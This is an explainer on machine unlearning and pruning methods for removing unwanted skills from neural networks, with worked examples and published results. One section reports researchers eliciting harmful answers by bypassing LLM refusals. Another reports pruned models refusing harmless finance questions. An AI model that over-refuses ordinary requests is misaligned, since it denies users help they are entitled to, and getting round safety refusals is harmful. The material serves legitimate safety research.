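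*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) reports figures that would lead to this mistake. On Llama-3.1-8B, whose forget and retain scores both started at about 50, a method called KL lowered the forget score by 2.0 points and had no measurable effect on the retain score. The method GD lowered them by 6.3 and 1.5 points, a ratio of about 4, and NPO by 22.9 and 15.8, a ratio of about 1.4. KL has by far the best ratio (strictly, it divides by zero), but the paper describes KL's forgetting as limited. When the side effect is close to zero, measurement error in it can also change the ratio enormously. Researchers who use similar ratios to compare steering directions need a minimum effect size for the same reason.

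### Choosing by a single combined score

A combined score can penalise settings that do badly on either goal. One option is the *harmonic mean*. If $f$ is the fraction of the unwanted score removed and $c$ the fraction of capability kept, it is

$$\frac{2fc}{f+c},$$

which is near zero whenever $f$ or $c$ is. D removes three quarters of the unwanted score and keeps 86 per cent of capability, for a harmonic mean of 0.80. E gets 0.69, B 0.60 and A 0.54.

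That answer depends on where the capability scale starts. Suppose a cheaper model already scores 55, so users would abandon this one if it fell that low. If the engineer keeps the same settings but counts capability from 55 instead of zero, D keeps only a third of it and drops to 0.46. B now comes first with 0.55, just ahead of A with 0.54.

A combined score can also make very different outcomes look alike. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods by the harmonic mean of their scores for memorisation, privacy and utility. SimNPO came first with 0.53 and RMU second with 0.52, but their utility scores were 1.00 and 0.61. An engineer with a strict limit on lost capability would not regard them as nearly tied. Dorna and colleagues also warn that different ranking schemes can produce very different rankings.

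*Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses a more careful score, which counts forgetting only where it wasn't achieved by damaging performance on the retain set. The paper still reports separate tests of general ability.

### Damage budgets

A *damage budget* is the largest loss of capability that the engineer will accept, fixed in advance. The engineer discards every setting that loses more than this and picks the one with the lowest unwanted score from the rest. A budget of 2 points selects A, a budget of 5 selects B and a budget of 10 selects D. Unlike a weighted sum, a budget can select any point on the front. It is also easier to discuss with people who use the model, because they can object to a statement like "we will give up at most 5 points on this test".

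Stating the limit as a number matters because a description in words can fit more than one setting. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes its rule as choosing the settings with the sharpest fall on the target and minimal loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In the six-setting example, one reader could take that to mean A and another D.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use a precise budget. Their benchmark compares sparse autoencoders, and one of its tests is how well an engineer can remove hazardous biology knowledge from the model Gemma-2-2B by suppressing SAE features. The procedure runs as follows:

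1. Find the questions that the unmodified model answers correctly however the answer options are ordered. Do this for a set of hazardous biology questions called WMDP-bio and for four MMLU subjects unrelated to biology, such as US history and geography.
2. Suppress features at 16 different settings, which vary the number of features, the strength and how active a feature may be on ordinary text.
3. Keep only the settings with an accuracy above 0.99 on the MMLU questions.
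4. Report the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among those that remain.

The 0.99 is the required accuracy on the questions kept in the first step, not on all of MMLU. The unmodified model scores 1.00 on these by construction, so the limit allows the modified model to lose fewer than one in a hundred of the answers the original reliably got right. Leaving out the questions the original was guessing at removes a lot of noise, which would otherwise hide so small a loss.

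This budget is still narrow because its four subjects are unrelated to biology. Like a retain set that is too different from the forget set, it doesn't cover knowledge close to what is being removed, so an engineer who wants to keep ordinary biology would need a second budget for it. Removal can badly damage related knowledge. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a small model on the occupations and university majors of invented people, then tried to remove the occupations of some of them. RMU brought accuracy on the occupations close to guessing, but it also cut accuracy on the same people's majors from 99 to 19 per cent, whereas PINT kept accuracy on the majors at 97 per cent.

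Other budgets are much looser. Dorna and colleagues discard models that lose more than 20 per cent of their utility, which they consider unusable in practice. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) caps *perplexity* on the retain set at 10. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The paper describes the cap as an operational guardrail, not a universal cutoff. The exact cap hardly matters in its comparison, since its own method leaks the least unwanted information under every cap from 5 to 50. Removing the cap can change the result, however. In one test without a cap, a rival method called GRU leaks less (38 per cent against 47), but its perplexity is 79, compared with 3.3 for the paper's method.

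In the six-setting example, raising the limit on lost capability from 9 to 10 points changes the choice from B to D, which cuts the unwanted score from 45 to 20. The rule also gives no weight to capability losses within the limit. With a limit of 5, it selects B over A, though B loses four times as much capability and lowers the unwanted score by only 5 more points. For both reasons, the engineer should look at the neighbouring settings on the front before accepting the one the rule selects.

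Checking that a loss stays within a small limit requires a large test. On 1,000 questions, the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 70 per cent has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so A's loss of 1 point could easily be chance. Testing the model on the same questions before and after the intervention reduces the error, and the engineer can then require the whole confidence interval for the loss to stay within the limit. If the engineer tries many settings, the one with the best result probably looks better than it is, partly by chance, so the engineer should choose the setting on one set of questions and measure its loss again on another.

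### Moving the front with better data

If no setting on the front is good enough, the engineer can try to improve the front itself, for instance by choosing a different forget set and retain set. Liu, Lin and colleagues argued in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (April 2026) that this choice deserves as much attention as the unlearning method. They observe that in practice unlearning tends to start with one bad output and a huge collection of training data, and someone has to work out which examples to forget and which to retain. A choice of data is a *data Pareto improvement* if it improves forgetting or retention without harming the other.

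Their method, RASLIK, compares gradients. For the bad output $y$ and each training example $x$, it estimates

$$\cos(\nabla\ell(y), \nabla\ell(x)),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss. A value near 1 means that training on $x$ also makes $y$ more likely, so $x$ goes into the forget set. Examples with the most negative values go into the retain set, because training on them makes $y$ less likely. Raising the loss on the first set and lowering it on the second then push the weights in similar directions, with less of the conflict between gradients that retraining methods otherwise have to manage. To save time, RASLIK compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which cuts a search through 52,000 examples from 6,480 seconds to 42.

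Liu and colleagues tested this on every combination of two models, two unlearning methods and two datasets. In one dataset, the word "Howdy!" triggered science-fiction answers, and the other contained facts about an invented world. They compared RASLIK with random selection, two kinds of text search, and "oracle" selection, which uses the true labels to pick the forget set. RASLIK was on the Pareto front in all eight combinations.

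This is weaker evidence than it sounds. With only a few methods and two goals, a method can get onto the front by doing well on one goal alone, and random selection was on it in five of the eight combinations. In one of those, it left about twice as much of the unwanted behaviour as RASLIK (0.57 against 0.27) but had a much better retain score (0.84 against 0.56). RASLIK beat oracle selection on both goals in only one combination. The scores are also noisy. For one model and unlearning method, the paper reports oracle selection on the "Howdy!" data twice, with retain scores of 0.21 and 0.15. These differ by more than oracle selection and RASLIK do in either comparison.

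The results on TOFU, a standard benchmark about invented authors, are better. RASLIK beat oracle selection on both goals in three of four combinations, in one case lowering the forget score from 0.50 to 0.23 while raising the retain score from 0.45 to 0.47. So the choice of data can matter a lot. But Liu and colleagues tested each choice at only one operating point, which can't show that the whole front moved. To show that, they would have to run every choice of data over a range of strengths and compare the curves.

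If better data did move the front, the engineer could get a lower unwanted score with the same budget. For example, if D's capability rose from 60 to 65, an engineer with a budget of 5 points would choose D instead of B, and the unwanted score would fall from 45 to 20.

### Where the budget comes from

How much capability loss is acceptable depends on what people use the model for and how much harm the unwanted skill could do, not on the shape of the front. The same six settings could describe a coding assistant for hospitals, where losing 4 points of capability might mean serious errors, or a free demonstration that nobody depends on. The engineer should set the limit before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to accept whatever loss the favourite method caused.

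Besides a limit on lost capability, the engineer needs to set the smallest effect that would make the intervention worthwhile. If ransomware is only under control at an unwanted score of 25 or less, and users can accept losing at most 5 points of capability, none of the six settings meets both requirements. B stays within the limit but leaves too much of the unwanted skill, and D removes enough of the skill but loses too much capability. The engineer then has to find a better way of choosing components, or leave them alone and rely on a safeguard outside the model.

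## Removing components by the ratio of their importance

One way to lose less capability is to start with the components that matter most to the unwanted function and least to the wanted ones. An engineer can score every component on the forget set and on the retain set, divide the first score by the second, and remove the components with the highest ratios. Pochinkov and Schoots call their version of this rule *selective pruning*. They score a neuron $n$ as

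$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_f, n)}{I(D_r, n) + \epsilon},$$

where $I$ is the neuron's importance on a dataset and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

They tried four measures of importance. All four use only the neuron's activations $z$ on the tokens of the dataset:

- frequency, the share of tokens on which $z$ is above zero
- mean absolute activation, the average of $|z|$
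- root mean square, the square root of the average of $z^2$
- standard deviation, which measures how far $z$ typically lies from its own average.

The measures can give very different results when used to compare, for example, a neuron whose activation is always 1 with one whose activation is 10 on one token in a hundred and zero otherwise.

| Measure | Always 1 | 10 on one token in 100 |
|---|---|---|
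| Frequency | 1 | 0.01 |
| Mean absolute activation | 1 | 0.1 |
| Root mean square | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.99 |

Frequency is a poor measure of importance for attention neurons because their negative values can carry as much information as their positive ones. Mean absolute activation performed well most consistently, and Pochinkov and Schoots used it for most of their results.

Activation size did badly as an importance score in the experiments of Shilov and colleagues. Dividing by the retain score helps, since a neuron that is equally active on all text gets a ratio of about 1 and ranks low. Any factor that is the same on both datasets, such as the length of the neuron's output weights, also cancels out (apart from the effect of $\epsilon$). But the ratio still doesn't measure whether later layers use the activation.

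The full procedure is a loop:

1. Run the model on both datasets and record the activations. Pochinkov and Schoots used a sample of 100,000 next-token predictions.
2. Compute the ratio for every neuron.
3. Delete the highest-scoring 2 per cent of feed-forward neurons.
4. Test the model on both datasets, then go back to the first step with the pruned model.

Pochinkov and Schoots pruned until no feed-forward neurons were left, to trace the effect from start to finish. An engineer with a limit on acceptable damage would stop once the loss on the retain set reached that limit. Rescoring the neurons after each pruning step can reveal backups for those already removed. On OPT-1.3B, a Meta language model with 1.3 billion parameters, rescoring made little difference at first, and pruning in a single step did slightly better. Later, accuracy on code oddly rose as single-step pruning removed more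 neurons.

### Five neurons

Suppose the engineer has measured these importances for five neurons.

| Neuron | Forget | Retain | Ratio with $\epsilon = 0$ | Ratio with $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| n2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 8.3 |
| n3 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 1.8 |
| n4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| n5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

With no constant, n3 ranks first, although it supplies only 1 per cent of the total forget importance. Removing it does little harm, but if the engineer can remove only a fixed number of neurons, it wastes one of those removals. Its ratio is also unreliable, because a measurement error of 0.001 in its retain importance would halve the ratio. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, n2 ranks first. The constant therefore works much like the minimum effect size that an engineer needs when choosing an operating point by ratio. The constant can also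 be too large. At $\epsilon = 1$, differences in retain importance affect the ranking so little that n1 comes first.

Removing n2 and n3 eliminates 27 per cent of the total forget importance and 2.5 per cent of the retain importance. Removing n4 as well raises these totals to 48 and 17 per cent, and also removing n1 raises them to 95 and 56 per cent. An engineer who could accept losing 5 per cent of the retain importance would stop after n2 and n3. That would leave in place n1, the most mixed neuron, which has 47 per cent of the forget importance. The rule therefore postpones the problem of mixed components rather than solving it, and works well only if the unwanted function depends heavily on neurons like n2.

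Removing neurons in order of their ratio (with $\epsilon$ at zero) would be close to the best possible plan for any budget if the effects of removing each neuron simply added up. Real effects don't, because one neuron can compensate for the removal of another. Losing 2.5 per cent of average retain importance could also mean losing all of some rare but valuable skill.

### Removing coding ability

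Pochinkov and Schoots mainly tested removing coding ability. In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model they tried, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35 per cent when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5 per cent, and by about 80 per cent when general accuracy had fallen by 20 per cent. Code accuracy therefore fell by about 7 per cent for each 1 per cent of general accuracy lost over the first 5 per cent, but by only about 3 per cent for each 1 per cent over the next 15. The five-neuron example has the same pattern, since the specialised neurons are removed first and removing the mixed ones does more damage to the wanted function.

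Accuracy here means predicting the next token correctly, and much of a program consists of line breaks, brackets and other tokens that are easy to predict. A 35 per cent fall therefore doesn't measure how often the model could still write a working program. Pochinkov and Schoots also calculated accuracy without the 50 most common tokens, and the pruning then looked slightly more selective. When perplexity on code rose 64-fold, it doubled on general text.

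How well the method worked depended on the pair of functions. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. In image classifiers, the ability to recognise birds was easy to separate from the ability to recognise everything else. The results also depended on which function was removed. When the task was to remove general text and keep code, mean absolute activation was no longer the best measure for feed-forward neurons, and pruning attention neurons by some of the scores worked less well than pruning at random.

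### Specialised neurons and dropout

Pochinkov and Schoots also compared feed-forward neurons with attention neurons. For each model, the table gives the largest gap they found, in percentage points, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text. *Dropout* means switching off a random share of activations at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

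| Model | Dropout in training | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 10% | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 10% | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 10% | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | none | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Feed-forward neurons were the better target in the three models trained with dropout, and there was no real difference in Pythia. Removing whole attention heads worked less well than removing individual attention neurons in all three models where the researchers tried it. These figures help compare targets but don't predict results within a budget, because the largest gap can occur after the model has lost much of its general ability.

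The link with dropout surprised the researchers, who had expected dropout to make networks store functions redundantly and so make them harder to separate. They now suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, and cite a 2023 finding that it suppresses superposition. If they are right, developers could train models to be easier to edit, for example by adding dropout to the attention neurons as well.

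The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the four models also differ in training data and architecture, and only one had no dropout. A proper test would train the same model with and without dropout.

### Removing toxicity

For a second test, Pochinkov and Schoots used online comments that people had rated for toxicity, with the most toxic as the forget set and the least toxic as the retain set. They removed attention neurons from GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, 0.5 per cent at a time until perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.5. They chose that limit to match an earlier method, which fine-tunes a model on toxic text and then subtracts the resulting change in its weights.

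| Model | Toxic responses | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large before pruning | 3.5% | 18.0 | – |
| GPT-2 Large after pruning | 0.3% | 18.5 | – |
| Llama-2-7B before pruning | 1.5% | 7.90 | 33.6 |
| Llama-2-7B after pruning | 0.0% | 7.94 | 33.0 |

The earlier method had cut toxic responses from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent with the same increase in perplexity. Pruning therefore did at least as well, although the starting points differ because Pochinkov and Schoots could not reproduce the original baseline exactly. Each percentage is based on 1,000 responses to a single prompt, so the improvement in Llama 2 is about 15 fewer toxic responses.

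The Llama 2 result came from one step, which removed 0.5 per cent of feed-forward neurons and 0.5 per cent of attention neurons. After a second step of the same size, MMLU accuracy fell to zero and perplexity rose above 100,000. Guessing would score 25 per cent on MMLU, so the model had presumably stopped producing valid answers. The count of toxic responses stayed at zero because incoherent text is rarely toxic.

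Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the second step deleted a few feed-forward neurons with very large activations, which affect how the model rescales its vectors between layers. Ranking by ratio doesn't prevent this, because the ratio ignores how large the importances are. A neuron with an importance of 90 for the unwanted function and 30 for the wanted one has a ratio of 3, so it is removed before a neuron with importances of 0.2 and 0.1, even though it is 300 times more important to the wanted function. An engineer can avoid the problem by exempting components that the wanted function needs from removal before ranking the rest. Testing one step beyond the chosen operating point can also show whether the model is close to collapse.

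### Shrinking weights in place of deleting them

*Selective synaptic dampening* (SSD) applies the ratio to single weights, and uses Fisher information as the importance score. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, introduced it for image classifiers. For each weight $w_i$, they compute the Fisher information $F_{f,i}$ on the forget set and $F_{D,i}$ on all the training data. If

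$$F_{f,i} > \alpha F_{D,i},$$

they multiply the weight by

$$\beta_i = \min\left(\frac{\lambda F_{D,i}}{F_{f,i}},\, 1\right).$$

The method shrinks a weight only if it is more than $\alpha$ times as important to the forget set as to the full data, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the weight remains. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight that is 9 times as important to the forget set stays as it is. A weight with a ratio of 12.5 shrinks to 8 per cent of its size, and one with a ratio of 200 shrinks to 0.5 per cent.

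Foster and colleagues argue that deletion is too crude because it treats a weight just over the threshold like one far above it, but their own settings come close to deletion. For most tests on one of their two networks they used $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, which leave each selected weight with no more than a tenth of its size. For face recognition they used $\alpha = 50$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, which leave at most 0.2 per cent.

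Using all the training data in place of the retain set lets the engineer compute $F_D$ once, store it, discard the data and reuse the result for every later request. But it limits the size of the forget set. If the forget set makes up a fraction $q$ of the training data, $F_D$ is at least $qF_f$, so the ratio $F_f/F_D$ can't exceed $1/q$. At $\alpha = 10$, the method would select no weights if the forget set made up more than a tenth of the data.

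Foster and colleagues tested SSD on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. SSD changed 1.7 per cent of one network's weights to make it forget rockets. Accuracy on rockets fell from 81 per cent to zero, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3 per cent to 74.5. An older method based on Fisher information, which adds noise to all the weights, left accuracy on the other classes at 1.2 per cent and took about 240 times as long.

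Pochinkov and Schoots later ran selective pruning on the same task with a vision transformer. Two of the methods in the table need further training. One trains the network partly to imitate an incompetent network, and the other ("amnesiac") retrains it with random labels on the forget set. Each cell gives three percentages: accuracy on the other classes, accuracy on the forgotten class, and the success rate of a *membership inference attack*, which tries to recognise the forgotten images as training data.

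| Method | Forgetting rockets | Forgetting mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 89.8 / 93.9 / 98.6 | 89.8 / 94.7 / 92.8 |
| Retraining without the class | 90.1 / 0.0 / 3.2 | 90.0 / 0.0 / 0.7 |
| Incompetent teacher | 87.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 87.5 / 44.0 / 0.0 |
| Amnesiac | 86.4 / 0.0 / 2.4 | 86.8 / 0.0 / 1.2 |
| SSD | 88.9 / 0.0 / 0.8 | 88.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Selective pruning | 89.4 / 0.0 / 3.8 | 89.5 / 3.0 / 2.8 |

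The goal is to match the retrained network, so an attack rate below that network's isn't necessarily better. Errors about rockets that no ordinary network would make could reveal what a network has forgotten. Selective pruning kept the most accuracy on the other classes, while SSD made the network forget mushrooms more completely. Both methods did well, but an image class is easy to remove because the classes never overlap and each has its own output. Ransomware and backup software are not separated in this way.

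### The trouble with a fixed threshold

SSD's results depend heavily on $\alpha$. In *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (2024), Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup replaced Fisher information with a measure of how strongly each weight affects the size of the network's output, which removes the need for labelled data. They varied $\alpha$ while making a network forget rockets. Before unlearning, the network's accuracy was 76.3 per cent on the other classes and 80.9 per cent on rockets.

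| $\alpha$ | Other classes | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 74.7% | 0% |
| 10 | 75.7% | 0% |
| 25 | 76.1% | 0% |
| 50 | 76.3% | 71.9% |

Intermediate thresholds work well, but the range that works varies from task to task. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening*, report that for the original SSD this range was about 10 to 80 when rockets were a class of their own, but only about 5 to 25 when they were part of a larger class of vehicles. The images were the same in both cases, but in the second the network gave rockets the same label as images it had to keep classifying correctly, which left the engineer much less room for error.

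A threshold that works for most classes can fail badly on another. At $\alpha = 10$, forgetting the class "baby" cut one network's accuracy on the other classes from 76 to 44 per cent. The threshold caused this damage, because Schoepf and colleagues made the same network forget babies with a different $\alpha$ and keep an accuracy of 76.1 per cent. The network's ability to recognise babies was therefore separable from its other functions, even though CIFAR-100 also contains boys, girls, men and women, which might be expected to rely on the same weights.

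Their adaptive version sets $\alpha$ so that the method changes a chosen share of the weights. In per cent, this share is

$$\log\left(1 + 100\,\frac{|D_f|}{|D|}\right).$$

With natural logarithms, the formula changes 0.7 per cent of the weights when the forget set is 1 per cent of the data, and 2.4 per cent when it is 10 per cent. It assumes that similar examples share weights, so that forgetting twice as many examples takes fewer than twice as many changes. The formula avoided the failure on babies but gave slightly lower accuracy in some other cases. When the researchers used it to make a network that predicts delivery delays forget mislabelled records, accuracy rose from 86.2 to 87.1 per cent with 2.5 per cent of the records mislabelled, but fell from 86.6 to 82.5 per cent with 10 per cent mislabelled.

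They also found that $\lambda$ hardly mattered unless it was zero, in which case accuracy dropped sharply. They take this as evidence that shrinking weights is better than deleting them. The advantage probably comes from trials with a low threshold, where the formula leaves weights with a low ratio nearly intact, while $\lambda = 0$ deletes them. At $\alpha = 10$, a selected weight keeps at most 1 per cent of its size with $\lambda = 0.1$, which is little different from deleting it.

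In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) found that the original code mistakenly averages the gradients within each batch of examples before squaring them, so gradients with opposite signs cancel out. Gradients from a single class are likely to be more alike than gradients from mixed data, so they cancel less. The old scores therefore probably made weights look more specialised than they were.

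The corrected version brought accuracy closer to that of retrained networks, but forgetting then varied much more between training runs. Lanyon and colleagues kept the old value of $\alpha$, which may no longer suit the corrected scores. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) still uses the method as a baseline, applying it to single training records with the original values of 10 and 1.

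### Selective pruning on newer models

Later tests of selective pruning have been less favourable. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) compared it with their own methods on four Gemma and Llama models, using school mathematics and Python programming as the two skills. It removed mathematics while keeping programming, but failed completely when used to remove programming and keep mathematics. In that test, the models produced nonsense after losing only 0.01 per cent of their neurons, or about 46 neurons in Llama-3-8B.

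Li and colleagues suggest that the two skills share neurons, and they show two in Gemma-2b that are most active on programming terms but also respond to numbers. Sharing may be part of the explanation, but neurons that are equally active on both skills have a ratio of about 1, so the method would not choose them among the first 46. Losing a shared skill should also produce wrong answers before it produces gibberish. The failure looks more like the collapse of Llama 2, where the method deleted neurons that the model needs to produce any text. Mean absolute activation can easily miss such a neuron if it is active on only a few tokens in the retain set.

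Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, adapted the ratio to models that take both images and text. Their method, MANU, adds up four importance measures based on those of Pochinkov and Schoots. Three of them compare a neuron's activity on images with text to its activity on text alone. For mean absolute activation, the measure is

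$$\frac{|\bar z_{image} - \bar z_{text}|}{\bar z_{image} + \bar z_{text} + \epsilon}.$$

This is a strange way to look for knowledge. A neuron that is strongly and equally active whether the model is given a person's photograph or their written name could be where the model stores facts about them, yet it scores zero on every measure except the fourth, which uses variance. MANU still ranked first or second among the methods the researchers compared on a benchmark of invented people, whose profiles the models had learned by fine-tuning.

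MANU did much worse on real people. *PPU-Bench* (Guang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could forget particular facts about 500 public figures that the models had learned in their original training. In one test, Qwen3-VL-8B had to forget sensitive facts and keep the rest. MANU barely changed the model's accuracy on questions with images about the sensitive facts, which went from 65.31 to 65.26 per cent, but its score on MMBench, a general test, fell from 90.1 to 87.2. In another test, where the facts to forget differed from person to person, accuracy on those facts fell from 62.5 to 56.3 per cent and the MMBench score dropped to 75.1.

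MANU or its settings are part of the problem, because a retraining method cut accuracy in the first test to 35.4 per cent and lost only 0.3 points on MMBench. But Guang and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning stores invented facts in a small part of the network, whereas facts from the original training are spread more widely. If so, a rule that looks for specialised neurons would work on the invented facts but find little to remove for facts from the original training.

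Other researchers still use the ratio but don't rely on deletion alone. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) starts with selective pruning, then fine-tunes only the weights with a high ratio of Fisher information. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) skips the pruning and uses a ratio of gradients to choose which weights to fine-tune, which worked better than fine-tuning all of them. Mistakes in the ranking should do less damage with fine-tuning than with deletion, because a weight that serves both functions can keep part of the wanted one when it is adjusted, but not when it is set to zero.

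## Removing only what the wanted function does not need

Ranking neurons by ratio can delete one that the whole model depends on. The *set-difference rule* guards against this by protecting the components that matter most to the wanted function before it removes anything. The engineer takes the top fraction $q$ of components for the forget set and discards any that are also in the top fraction $p$ for the retain set:

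$$S(p,q) = S_{forget}(q) \setminus S_{retain}(p).$$

The engineer then removes whatever is left in $S$. The rule originated in 2024, in research on safety-critical weights.

Among the five neurons in the ratio example, the top three for forgetting are n1, n2 and n4. The ranking for retaining starts with n5, n1 and n4. Which neurons are removed depends on how many from the retaining ranking the engineer protects.

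| Protected | Removed | Forget importance removed | Retain importance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| n5, n1, n4 | n2 | 26% | 2.4% |
| n5, n1 | n2, n4 | 47% | 17% |
| n5 | n1, n2, n4 | 94% | 56% |

Unlike the ratio rule, the set-difference rule does not remove n3, because n3 never ranks near the top for forgetting. It would also have kept the neuron with importances of 90 and 30, provided the retain set showed how important that neuron was.

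The two cutoffs are crude. If the engineer protects three neurons, n4 gets the same protection as n5, though n5 is three times as important to the wanted function. If the engineer protects only two, n4 is removed entirely. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) uses a graded contrast between the two datasets instead of a set difference. It also lists earlier work that used set differences to change how models do mathematics or creative tasks, so the rule isn't specific to safety.

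### Signed importance scores

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, applied the rule to single weights. They call their version B-TAP, for Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning. To find the weights behind a harmful response, they multiply each weight by its gradient, as SNIP does, but keep the sign:

$$I(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right],$$

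where $L$ is the model's loss on the harmful response. Setting $w$ to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I(w)$.

A weight of 0.5 with an average gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful response less likely. A second weight of 0.5 with a gradient of +0.2 has a score of +0.1, and removing it should make the harmful response more likely. An unsigned score ranks these two weights equally, even though removing them should have opposite effects. B-TAP selects only weights with strongly negative scores.

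For the retain set, Orgad and colleagues use absolute values. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.1 on half of the ordinary examples and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half, the signed average is zero, even though the weight affects every example. The average size of the change is 0.1, which is a better guide to whether the weight needs protection. They also say that the sign is more sensitive to noise and harder to interpret on general tasks. In their tests, using signed scores for removal and unsigned scores for protection gave the best trade-off.

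Like other gradient scores, these can miss backups, so B-TAP uses them only to choose the weights. The evidence that a weight matters comes from removing the chosen set and testing the model.

### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues tested the chat models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The forget set was 412 harmful requests with compliant responses, which the researchers obtained from each model after disabling its refusals. The retain set was 412 ordinary instructions and answers from the public Alpaca dataset, with no safety-related prompts. A smaller retain set of 128 examples worked less well, and larger ones did not meaningfully improve results. Results were also substantially better when the researchers scored plain text without the special markers that separate chat turns, possibly because the markers shift the scoring toward weights that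 handle conversation format.

They chose $p$ and $q$ separately for each model by trying many combinations on 100 further requests. Among the settings with a harmfulness score below 0.1, they took the one with the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. If no setting scored that low, they took the least harmful one that kept at least 90 per cent of the original accuracy.

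| Model | Top fraction for harmful responses ($q$) | Protected fraction ($p$) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.004% | 0.07% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0007% | 0.007% |

The best $p$ for one model was ten times the best $p$ for another, so an engineer can't simply reuse published values.

The rule removed about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of each model's weights, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. If that range is accurate for Llama, the rule removed at most about a quarter of the weights ranked highest for harmful responses. The rest, roughly three quarters, were also in the protected set. By chance, only 0.07 per cent of them would have been in that set. So most of the weights that contribute strongly to harmful answers also contribute strongly to ordinary ones, and the rule removes only the minority that don't.

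That minority was enough to have a large effect. The researchers tested the models on a separate set of requests about malware, physical harm, hate speech, privacy violations and adult content. An automated grader scored each response from 0 to 1, and only compliant, specific and relevant responses scored highly. The harmfulness scores in this table come from a test that bypassed the models' refusals.

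| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 68% → 64% | 69% → 65% |
| Average on six reasoning and language tests | 63% → 58% | 66% → 62% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 6.8 → 7.1 | 5.2 → 5.6 |

Orgad and colleagues describe general ability as largely intact. Losing 4 or 5 points may well be worth it to remove nearly all harmful answers, but an engineer with a limit of 2 points would have to reject both models. The largest losses were in instruction following, and they came with a rise in unnecessary refusals.

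Pruning also reduced harmful answers for reasons other than refusal. In the hardest adversarial test, where the models could no longer refuse, Llama's score dropped from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned model often produced incoherent or repetitive text where the original had given usable instructions. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Across 12 combinations of model and attack in five other kinds of adversarial test, pruning reduced harmfulness by 32 to 99.5 per cent.

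Results on the hardest test were much better when the requests came from the same collection as the forget set. Orgad and colleagues could reduce harmfulness by 82 per cent in Llama and 91 per cent in the larger Qwen model while losing no more than 5 points on TriviaQA. Those figures may come from different settings of $p$ and $q$, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. Still, an engineer who tests only on requests like those used for scoring could easily overestimate the effect.

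The removed weights seem to matter more for producing harmful text than for knowing about it. The pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful when their refusals were bypassed, although a grader's average rating of the explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5-14B. Later fine-tuning on harmful examples also restores much of the ability to produce harmful text, which suggests that the knowledge remained.

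### Harmless questions that look risky

Standard benchmarks contain few requests that a cautious model might mistake for harmful ones. Orgad and colleagues therefore wrote harmless questions about personal finance, where models also learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. The table shows the share of each type of response before and after pruning.

| Model | Long answers | Apologies | Refusals |
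|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% → 12.1% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.7% → 93.3% | 0% → 73.0% | 0% → 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.8% → 89.7% | 0% → 45.9% | 0% → 0.5% |

Llama became nearly useless for financial advice, while the Qwen models usually apologised and then answered anyway. Llama's TriviaQA score fell by only 4 points, so testing on TriviaQA alone would not have revealed how badly its financial advice had suffered.

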